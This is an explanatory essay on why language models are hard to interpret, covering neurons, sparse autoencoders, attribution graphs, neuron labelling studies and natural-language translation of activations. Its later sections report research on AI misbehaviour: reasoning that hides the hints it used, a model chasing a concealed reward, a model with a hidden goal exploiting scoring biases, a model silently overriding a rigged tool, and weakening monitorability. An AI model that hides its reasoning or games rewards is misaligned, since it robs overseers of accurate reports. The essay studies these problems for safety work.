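The method may also not carry over to science. Newsroom America reports that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that it was hard to judge how completely the grandmasters had understood AlphaZero's ideas. A chess player can win with a move they can't fully justify, but scientists have to explain their methods to their peers. A physicist who had only learned to guess a network's answers would probably not satisfy them.

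## Language models: reading features, neurons and circuits

Features in a language model should be easier to name than those in a chess or protein network, because language models learn from text that people wrote. A feature for French words or legal jargon, for example, has an obvious name. If researchers still can't explain these models, a lack of names for features is unlikely to be the main reason, and the network's structure or size must account for more of the difficulty.

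### Attention, MLP neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers, like the protein model ESM-2. The model cuts a text into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to each list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as a running sum:

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

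Here rᵢ is the list for one token after layer i, aᵢ is what attention adds and mᵢ is what the hidden neurons add. The running sum is called the residual stream. It is formed by residual connections, which InceptionV1 lacked. After the last layer, the model converts r into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

Attention is the only part that moves information from one token's position to another. For each position q, it calculates a weight A_qk for every position k up to and including q, then computes the sum Σₖ A_qk vₖ, where vₖ is a list of numbers calculated from the stream at position k. After "The secretaries near the cars", the next word should be "have", not "has", so attention has to carry the plural from "secretaries" to the end of the phrase.

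Researchers call a transformer's hidden layers, which process each position separately, MLPs (short for multilayer perceptrons). In older models a neuron computes ReLU(w·r + b). Many recent ones use a gated neuron,

h = SiLU(g·r) · (u·r), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z).

SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The first factor therefore works as a gate, and the second determines the sign of h. If the first factor is 3 and u·r is −4, the neuron's value is −12. So a gated neuron can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. Researchers call these its two poles and often describe them separately.

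The neuron then adds h·d to the residual stream, where d is a list of numbers learned in training. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, how much of d the neuron adds depends on the context, but d itself doesn't change. A description of the neuron therefore has to cover both the texts that make h large and the effect of adding d. The texts can look incoherent even when the effect looks simple.

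### A language model with one layer

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in this model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Depth can't be why these neurons are hard to interpret, since the model has only one hidden layer.

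Bricken and colleagues called a one-layer transformer with an MLP the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". Anthropic researchers had previously analyzed a one-layer transformer with attention but no MLP by rewriting its calculations so that they didn't need to interpret its hidden states. Adding an MLP with a ReLU made this rewriting impossible. The comparison resembles Søgaard's test, in which he adds one property to a transparent model. Both networks process language and use attention, so neither property can explain the difference. The MLP also adds parameters, but the ReLU's nonlinearity is what prevents an analyst from multiplying the weight matrices together.

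Whether this is a counterexample to Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque depends on what counts as small. Nobody can keep 512 neurons in mind at once, and the model learned from 100 billion tokens of varied text, but it is tiny by the standards of language models. Qwen3-8B, a modest open model, has 442,368 MLP neurons (36 layers of 12,288), according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that documents what each one does when researchers raise or lower its activation.

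Bricken and colleagues made the layer more readable with sparse autoencoders, which they trained on 8 billion recorded lists of neuron values. The autoencoders ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. They concentrated on one with 4,096, or eight per neuron, and argued that its typical feature was interpretable. They considered a set of features useful if people could say when each feature is active and how it affects later calculations, and if the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. They took no position on whether the model is really made of such features or the features are just a convenient description.

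### Polysemantic neurons without overlap

Bricken and colleagues also tried to train language models whose neurons would be readable from the start. In the most extreme version, only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no two directions are ever added together, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by its own token. Suppose the neuron is on only for A. The model then predicts A's token perfectly, but the rest of the time it can only split its probability equally between three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron has two meanings and is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its average loss is lower, at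 ln 2 = 0.69.

This argument relies on cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models to predict the next token. Image classifiers such as InceptionV1 are normally trained with it too, so the pressure for features to share neurons isn't specific to language.

The loss also depends on which features share a neuron. In the example, A could equally well share with B, C or D. But if A and B are followed by the same token, a neuron that is on for both identifies that token with certainty. The model then has to guess only between the tokens for C and D, which gives a loss of ½ ln 2 = 0.35, whereas a neuron for A and C still gives 0.69. When there are too few neurons, training therefore favours combining features that lead to similar predictions. Cammarata reported the same pattern in small image networks, where one neuron covered many kinds of car. A neuron that combines citations with Korean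 text is harder to explain this way, unless both have a similar, subtle effect on the next token.

### Tracing one answer through the layers

*Towards Monosemanticity* examined a model with only one layer, so it could not show how layers work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) introduced a method for following a calculation through many layers and demonstrated it on an 18-layer model. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, whose parts are easier to name.

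A sparse autoencoder copies the values in one place. A transcoder instead takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so it imitates the calculation. In the cross-layer version, the features of layer k are

zₖ = f(Uₖrₖ + bₖ),

where rₖ is the residual stream on its way into that layer's MLP and f is a curve that keeps most features at zero. Each feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one:

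m̂ᵢ = D₁ᵢz₁ + D₂ᵢz₂ + … + Dᵢᵢzᵢ.

The table Dₖᵢ contains the directions that layer k's features add at layer i. Training brings m̂ᵢ close to the real output mᵢ while keeping few features active.

Attention still complicates the calculation, because its weights depend on the text. But for any one prompt, the researchers can record those weights and hold them fixed, along with the numbers the model uses to rescale its values. *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, explains that one feature's effect on another is then linear. The researchers can calculate it by multiplying the first feature's value by a fixed number.

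Researchers draw the results as an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and by how much. Anthropic's best-known example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin".

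This example uses invented numbers to show how each link works. Suppose a Texas feature has a bias of −2. The Dallas features add 3.1, features for "state" add 0.9, and everything else adds −0.1. The total is 1.9, so the feature switches on. Without the Dallas features, the total would be −1.2 and the feature would stay off. The graph therefore has a strong link from Dallas to Texas and a weaker one from "state" to Texas.

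A graph like this is a hypothesis about the original model, because the researchers calculated its links in the replacement model. They test it by changing features and running the model again. If the model really uses Texas as a middle step, suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". Passing such a test is evidence that the Texas features help produce the answer, not just that Dallas, Texas and Austin often occur together.

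### Error terms and missing steps

The transcoder never imitates the MLPs perfectly. The researchers therefore calculate the difference between the real and the imitated output for each prompt,

eᵢ = mᵢ − m̂ᵢ,

and add it back as a fixed number. The graph then leads to exactly the same answer as the original model. These error terms appear as nodes in the graph, as the description of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making such graphs, shows. An error node can influence features and the final answer, but nothing in the graph explains where it came from. If the −0.1 in the invented example came from an error node, it would hardly matter. If 2.5 of the Texas feature's total did, the graph would have found the step without explaining it.

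The errors are not small overall. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* reports that even with the largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement chose the same most likely token as the original model on only 50 per cent of prompts. This figure measures how often the two networks agree, not how many prompts people understood. The networks may agree while calculating differently, or disagree only because of a small error between two nearly equally likely tokens. Still, on half of the prompts, the named features alone would have led to a different token. Anthropic's announcement *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps only "partially".

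Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He argued that papers made the damage look minor by reporting it on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes far more compute when it is already low.

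An attribution graph may show that attention carried information about Dallas to the end of the prompt, but it can't show why the model attended to Dallas rather than another word, because the graph holds the attention weights fixed. When finding the right word is the hard part of a prompt, the graph can leave out the most interesting step.

The transcoder can also make a calculation look shallower than it is. Its features can contribute directly to any later layer, which makes the graphs shorter but also means that a Dallas feature could add "Austin" near the end of the network without a Texas feature in between. The penalty on active features encourages this, since one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. The graph would then give the right answer but omit the Texas step that the model really used.

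Even features that seem meaningful need stricter testing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. According to Méloux and colleagues, several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

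### Circuits made of neurons

The case for training a second network rests on the claim that the original neurons are too mixed up to use. Arora and colleagues tested this claim with subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", and scored the model by how much it preferred the right verb:

score = (score of "are") − (score of "is").

They looked for the smallest circuit that preserves this preference. First they estimated how much each neuron contributes to it, then kept the top k neurons and set all the others to their average values over the dataset. They measured success as

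faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.8 and the averages 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also checked the reverse, that replacing just the circuit's neurons with their averages destroys the preference.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. These circuits were as small as those that sparse autoencoders produce, and they needed no error terms because the neurons are part of the model itself. The researchers selected the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 new pairs.

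Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier researchers had missed this. First, earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, mᵢ, which adds together the contributions of thousands of neurons. Circuits made of the neurons' own values were about 100 times smaller. As in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the nonlinear function in each neuron makes training more likely to line features up with neurons, but no such function acts on the individual numbers in mᵢ. Second, earlier researchers used a noisy method to estimate each neuron's contribution. A better method, which also needed only one backward pass through the network instead of ten, closed the remaining gap.

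They then repeated the exercise on questions about cities, states and capitals in the chat version of Llama. Small sets of neurons carried out individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons' values changed the answer. So the two-step account doesn't depend on transcoders. Two methods with different flaws found similar structure, so the structure is more likely to be in the models.

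However, these 200 neurons are a good explanation only of why the model chooses a plural verb over a singular one, not of how it produces English sentences. An average over sentences about parents, athletes and secretaries still contains everything those sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb should come next. The rest of the model, including attention, still does nearly everything other than choosing between "is" and "are".

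### What activates a neuron and what it adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that some neurons look polysemantic because researchers have studied only what activates them. They describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for prompts about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases the neuron adds "John", but an automated description of the texts that activate it didn't mention the name.

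Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool that lists the words associated with a direction in the residual stream, to find out what a neuron adds. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Elhage and colleagues found such neurons in their toy networks, but Shone and Dunlap's result is evidence that they are rare in trained language models. However, the J-lens describes directions only in words, so it may miss contributions that no word describes.

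Even with this result, the John neuron remains hard to understand in some respects. Its output has a clear meaning, but an analyst who sees it active must still check other neurons to tell whether the text is about hackers or the Bible. The name "John" also doesn't explain how the earlier layers recognized that a John was relevant in two such different contexts.

Shone and Dunlap answer another old objection, that a representation may change its meaning from layer to layer. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that most kept roughly the same effect. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Facts are therefore distributed across neurons, but people can often still tell what the individual neurons represent.

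### Labels for most neurons in two large models

Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

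The improvement could come from better tools, better models, or a looser definition of a job. Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on the definition. One neuron in the model responds to the *Titanic*, but when it is only weakly active, the text may be about other voyages, or about steam engines and other technologies of the time. The neuron therefore has one job if only strong activations count, but may have several if weak ones are included. He adds that some jobs that seem unrelated turn out not to be. For example, the tool looked only at the preceding words, so it missed that the *Titanic* neuron was active because "boat" came next.

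Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested some of this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper that Goodfire published in November. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. For each token, they set all but the strongest 7.8 per cent of the values in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

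They then sorted each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning the earlier components that activated the neuron and the later ones that used its output. Activations with similar circuits form a "mode". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Circuits define a neuron's job better than similarity between texts does, because they depend on what the network does rather than on what a reader finds similar. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons remain genuinely polysemantic.

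Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Given the description, tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95 per cent correct |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with values guessed from the description | Repairs 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
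| Write a text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

These tests partly address the complaint that "easily interpretable", as applied to Cammarata's image networks, seemed to mean only that someone had found a plausible description. A description that lets someone predict, imitate and trigger a neuron contains real information about it.

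The 95 per cent is easy to misread, though. Most random passages have nothing to do with a specialized neuron's topic, so even a vague description can be enough to rule them out. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and predictions based on the description are right 95 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron is active. In 100,000 passages, they would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 4,995 that don't. A harder test would use passages that are close to the topic but don't activate the neuron.

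Like feature visualization, the third test shows only the extreme end of a neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues partly justify this with their finding that neurons have most of their influence when their values are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Nobody had shown the same for an image network.

Pushing a neuron can also make it look more important than it is. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B both up and down and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The pushes were often larger than the typical size of the whole residual stream, so they show what a neuron's direction can do, which may be very different from what the neuron contributes to an ordinary answer.

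### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers measured how many neurons they had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

The share of neurons needed for each token fell with model size in all four dense families, which have no experts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

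| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This is probably the clearest evidence so far that size makes language models harder to explain. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect description that took ten seconds to read, reading the descriptions for a single token would take 33 days without a break. Søgaard makes the same argument about long film reviews, but bases it on judgement rather than a measured number.

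There may be fewer things to explain than there are neurons. In the modular addition networks, 5,000 neurons could follow the same formula as 500. If many of the 286,000 neurons are variations on a few patterns, a short summary might cover them. inneratom-ai counted the neurons but not the patterns, so this remains possible.

A comparison with Arora and colleagues' circuit also shows how much the size of an explanation depends on the question. About 200 neurons were enough to explain why Llama gave "are" a higher probability than "is". Keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact takes tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons per token, because the predictions must also be right about everything else, including grammar, topic, style and facts.

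inneratom-ai also questions how far the Goodfire figure reflects the neurons themselves. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8. When inneratom-ai ranked all of them together, it needed 12 per cent to stay within the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The model that Goodfire used relies less on the token itself when it chooses an expert, and inneratom-ai has yet to repeat the check there.

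Bushnaq's warning about linear scales also applies to the 2.9 per cent. If loss falls by 5 per cent with every doubling of compute, a rise of 2.9 per cent leaves the model about as good as one trained with two thirds of the compute. This is much less damage than Bushnaq reported for autoencoders in 2024, but it is not negligible. The weak activations that the researchers removed must contain something useful, perhaps small adjustments that no single description would include.

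### The choice of texts

The descriptions could also be accurate for ordinary text but fail elsewhere. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to understand language models partly to anticipate harmful behavior in situations nobody has seen before. A method that works on familiar documents may not help with that. testingthewaters would like the Goodfire tests repeated on random words, tokens known to make models behave strangely, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt.

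The last of these is the most demanding. A prompt might contain observations from an invented game with random rules, and the model has to predict the next one. No neuron can have been trained to represent that game's rules, because the game didn't exist during training. The model has to combine neurons and attention in a new way, and labels based on ordinary text could all be correct without explaining the answer. testingthewaters proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

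This objection applies to other networks too. A protein feature may be accurate for known protein families but misleading for a designed protein, as the prophage feature was misleading in unfamiliar genomes. But language models receive a much wider range of inputs, and their users keep inventing new ones.

### Legible parts and an understood whole

Cammarata's 90 per cent and Jacob Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons with a clear main function, while Hilton is concerned with how the whole model works. Someone who can translate 90 per cent of the words in a contract may still not know what it obliges them to do. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, also reports that Hilton thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of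 the field. Chris Potts, who called the essay little more than a hunch, said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

The October essay rested on preliminary audits, so "hunch" was a fair description of it. The word is less fair to later work on language models, because Tigges and colleagues made predictions that could have failed, and Shone and Dunlap reached similar conclusions with other methods and another model. Neither paper, however, explains how a large model writes a proof or decides to deceive someone. Hilton's figure of 0.01 per cent is best read as "almost nothing", since there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding.

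Understanding the parts falls short of understanding the whole mainly because of the way the parts combine. The 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B form about 98 billion pairs, and attention can combine the outputs of neurons at any two positions in a text. Most pairs surely don't matter for any one answer. But if an explanation depends on ten descriptions, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 35 per cent.

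People can use the parts of a language model they understand without tracing the full calculation behind an answer. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that further training had hidden in a model.

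Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, and now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Its reasons include models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, and the need to investigate recent misbehavior. The change is some evidence that the team didn't expect a full explanation soon, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

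### How much is due to language models as a type

As language models grow, their individual neurons seem to become easier to interpret, but the model as a whole seems to become harder to interpret. A model with only 512 neurons has to use many of them for several purposes, while a larger model can have separate neurons for more topics. This may be one reason why the neurons of Qwen3-32B look clearer than those of the 2023 model, although the tools, the training and the type of neuron also changed. In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, however, participants found neurons in larger vision models no easier to interpret. The effect on the whole model is less doubtful, since larger models need more neurons per token in all four dense families in inneratom-ai's study.

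There is less evidence that the type of network matters. Sparse autoencoders find nameable features in language models, as they do in protein, DNA and image networks. The dispute over whether superposition or something more ordinary makes neurons polysemantic has also gone much the same way for image and language models. In both cases, researchers first judged the neurons impossible to interpret, then found that their tools had caused some of the apparent disorder. Attention does create a difficulty that convolutional networks don't have, because the routes between positions change with every input. But this difficulty applies to transformers generally, including ESM-2 and vision transformers.

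Training data is a more plausible source of a real difference. An image classifier has to distinguish 1,000 categories and a chess network only has to play chess, but a language model has to continue recipes, contracts, computer programs and love letters, so a full explanation of it would have to cover more. Companies build larger models partly to handle this breadth, so in practice breadth and size grow together. inneratom-ai's measurement could help separate their effects. Researchers could train transformers of the same size on proteins and on text, allow each the same percentage rise in loss, and count how many neurons each needs per token.

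## What only language models add: explanations in their own words

A person can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An image classifier outputs only scores for its categories, and a chess network outputs only moves and an evaluation, so neither can produce an explanation. This ability to produce explanations is the best candidate for a difference in kind between language models and other deep networks. If everything a language model wrote about its own workings accurately described them, it would be the least opaque type of deep network.

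### Adding 36 and 59

In March 2025 Anthropic used attribution graphs to examine how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One makes rough estimates, such as adding something near 40 to something near 60, and arrives at about 92. The other, as ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks* describes, uses only the last digits to work out that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer, so the first path doesn't need to be accurate.

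The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It described the schoolbook method, in which 6 and 9 make 15, the 1 carries over, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader couldn't tell from the explanation that the model had computed the sum another way.

ByteByteGo attributes the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying, but it developed its own way of adding because that helped it predict the right numbers. The newsletter also claims that the part of Claude that writes explanations has no access to these methods. One sum can't support such a general claim, and Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists an October 2025 study that found evidence of models introspecting on their internal states.

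Other work on addition also found methods unlike carrying. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix, and propose that they add with the "clock" method known from modular addition. Goodfire describes a module that adds on several circles at once, including circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For 36 + 59, those three circles would give remainders of 1, 0 and 5, which all fit a sum ending in 5. Small networks that can output only a number also add on circles, so only the wrong description of the method, and not the hidden method itself, is specific to language models.

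### Reasoning written before the answer

An explanation requested after the answer can't influence it, but reasoning written before the answer can, because the model produces each token from the ones before it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it outputs a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it send that result through all the layers again. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, some of the work has to pass through the text, where people can read it.

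The text can still omit whatever decided the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favored that option, and another put the answer in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. For hints involving something improper, such as information obtained without authorization, the rates were 20 and 29 per cent.

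These rates are low, but copying a hinted answer takes so little calculation that the model can do it without writing anything down. The test is weaker evidence about long problems, where later steps depend on what the model wrote earlier.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment similar to the hint test on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released the same year. They asked the model for a random odd number, while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. However, the replies were just numbers, which gave the model little room to mention it. The effect also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers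 couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Newer models seem to need written reasoning less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. The Claude and GPT results come from different tests, so they don't show whether Chen and colleagues' 25 per cent would now be higher or lower. But they suggest that the readable part of the computation is shrinking, at least for problems that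 a model can now solve without writing out its reasoning.

### Translating hidden values into text

Researchers can also translate a model's hidden values into words directly, without relying on what the model writes. *LatentQA* trains a second language model, called a decoder, to answer open-ended questions about those values. Its training examples pair recorded values with questions and answers. However, the decoder can guess a plausible answer from the question alone. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar decoders, rewording a question shifted the decoders' scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction.

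Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, asks no questions. It is built like a sparse autoencoder, but has a paragraph of text in the middle instead of a list of active features. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a list of hidden values h from one layer, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and outputs a list ĥ. Training reduces the average of

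‖h − ĥ‖².

Anthropic explains that nobody knows what the hidden values encode, so nobody can check a description against the truth. The researchers instead count a description as good if the second model can rebuild the values from it. They score the two models by the share of the variation in the values that the second model recovers from the text, calculated the same way as r² for the chess probes.

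The reconstructor learns by ordinary back-propagation. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same values, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. It needs this different method because words are separate choices, and the error can't flow back through them.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries of ordinary passages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, instructed to describe what a language model would have in mind at the end of each passage. This first stage brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

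They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code that hid information in the exact wording of the descriptions. Paraphrasing would destroy such a code, but paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

A stronger test is to edit the description and see whether the model's behavior changes. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house", and had the reconstructor turn both versions of the description into hidden values. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own values at that position. With a large enough change, "rabbit" disappeared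 from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked cleanly only about half the time, but it is decent evidence that the description had captured a rhyme the model was planning.

This method is hard to transfer to a chess or protein network because a copy of such a network can't produce text. Researchers could train a separate language model to describe a chess network's values, perhaps starting from human commentary on games, and check its descriptions by reconstruction in the same way. But the descriptions would still have to be in words, and there are no words for some of AlphaZero's concepts.

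### Why a fluent translation can be wrong

A score of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variation unexplained, and it applies to the description as a whole, not to each sentence. For one passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that the passage never mentions. A false detail like this can still help the reconstructor, because the name of a Korean chronicle points to roughly the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction most, followed by false claims on a related subject, then unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims reliably.

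The rate of false claims about the text also stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction score rose, so a better score doesn't mean a more truthful description. The researchers trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. They base both habits on claims that can be checked against the passage. The most important claims, about what the model suspects or intends, can't be checked this way.

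The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer things that the hidden values don't contain. An audit of a Claude model with a hidden goal shows the difficulty. The model had learned from invented documents, supposedly by Oxford researchers, that the automated scoring used in training has certain biases, and it had learned to exploit them. AI agents using the autoencoder discovered this without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it had been trained on the same documents, and its explanations may have come partly from that training as well as from the hidden values. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find the hidden goal, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what one particular list of values contains.

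Simpler tools are less able to produce made-up content. The J-lens, for example, only lists words, using a fixed table of weights at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that works mostly by discarding groups of examples that give poor readings, but they still have to filter out misleading words afterwards. A list of words also can't express a suspicion or a plan the way a sentence can.

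A translation gives the contents of one layer at one token, but not the steps that produced them, so it can't replace a circuit. In one case, researchers used both. They had rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this.

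Translating everything isn't practical either. At 500 tokens per position, describing a single layer across a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Even if each sentence were easy to read, there would be too many for a person to get through, which is Søgaard's problem of size again.

### From full explanation to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless sees more promise in such tools than in complete explanations. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic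 Vision for Interpretability*.

A monitor can be useful without being a faithful explanation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The translations repeatedly mentioned the foreign language long before the reply began, which suggested that the model was treating small cues as signs of the user's native language. That led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The translations contained errors, but they helped the researchers find the cause, which could then be checked by other means.

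### Open-ended use

Language models may also be harder to explain because, unlike chess networks, they have no fixed task. testingthewaters quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and others cite this open-endedness as a reason for concern, because people discover new abilities, some harmful, years after a large model is trained.

The reply is that this is a matter of scope. An explanation of one answer doesn't get longer because the model can also do other tasks. About 200 neurons explain why Llama produces "are" rather than "is", whatever else people use it for. A chess network has only one task, yet nobody can fully explain how it evaluates a position. A company that used a language model only to sort film reviews would need an explanation only of that task.

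This reply is convincing for single answers and narrow uses. It helps less when a company wants assurance about how a public chatbot will behave. Users decide what to ask, so the company has to test a sample of situations and hope that the model behaves similarly in the rest.

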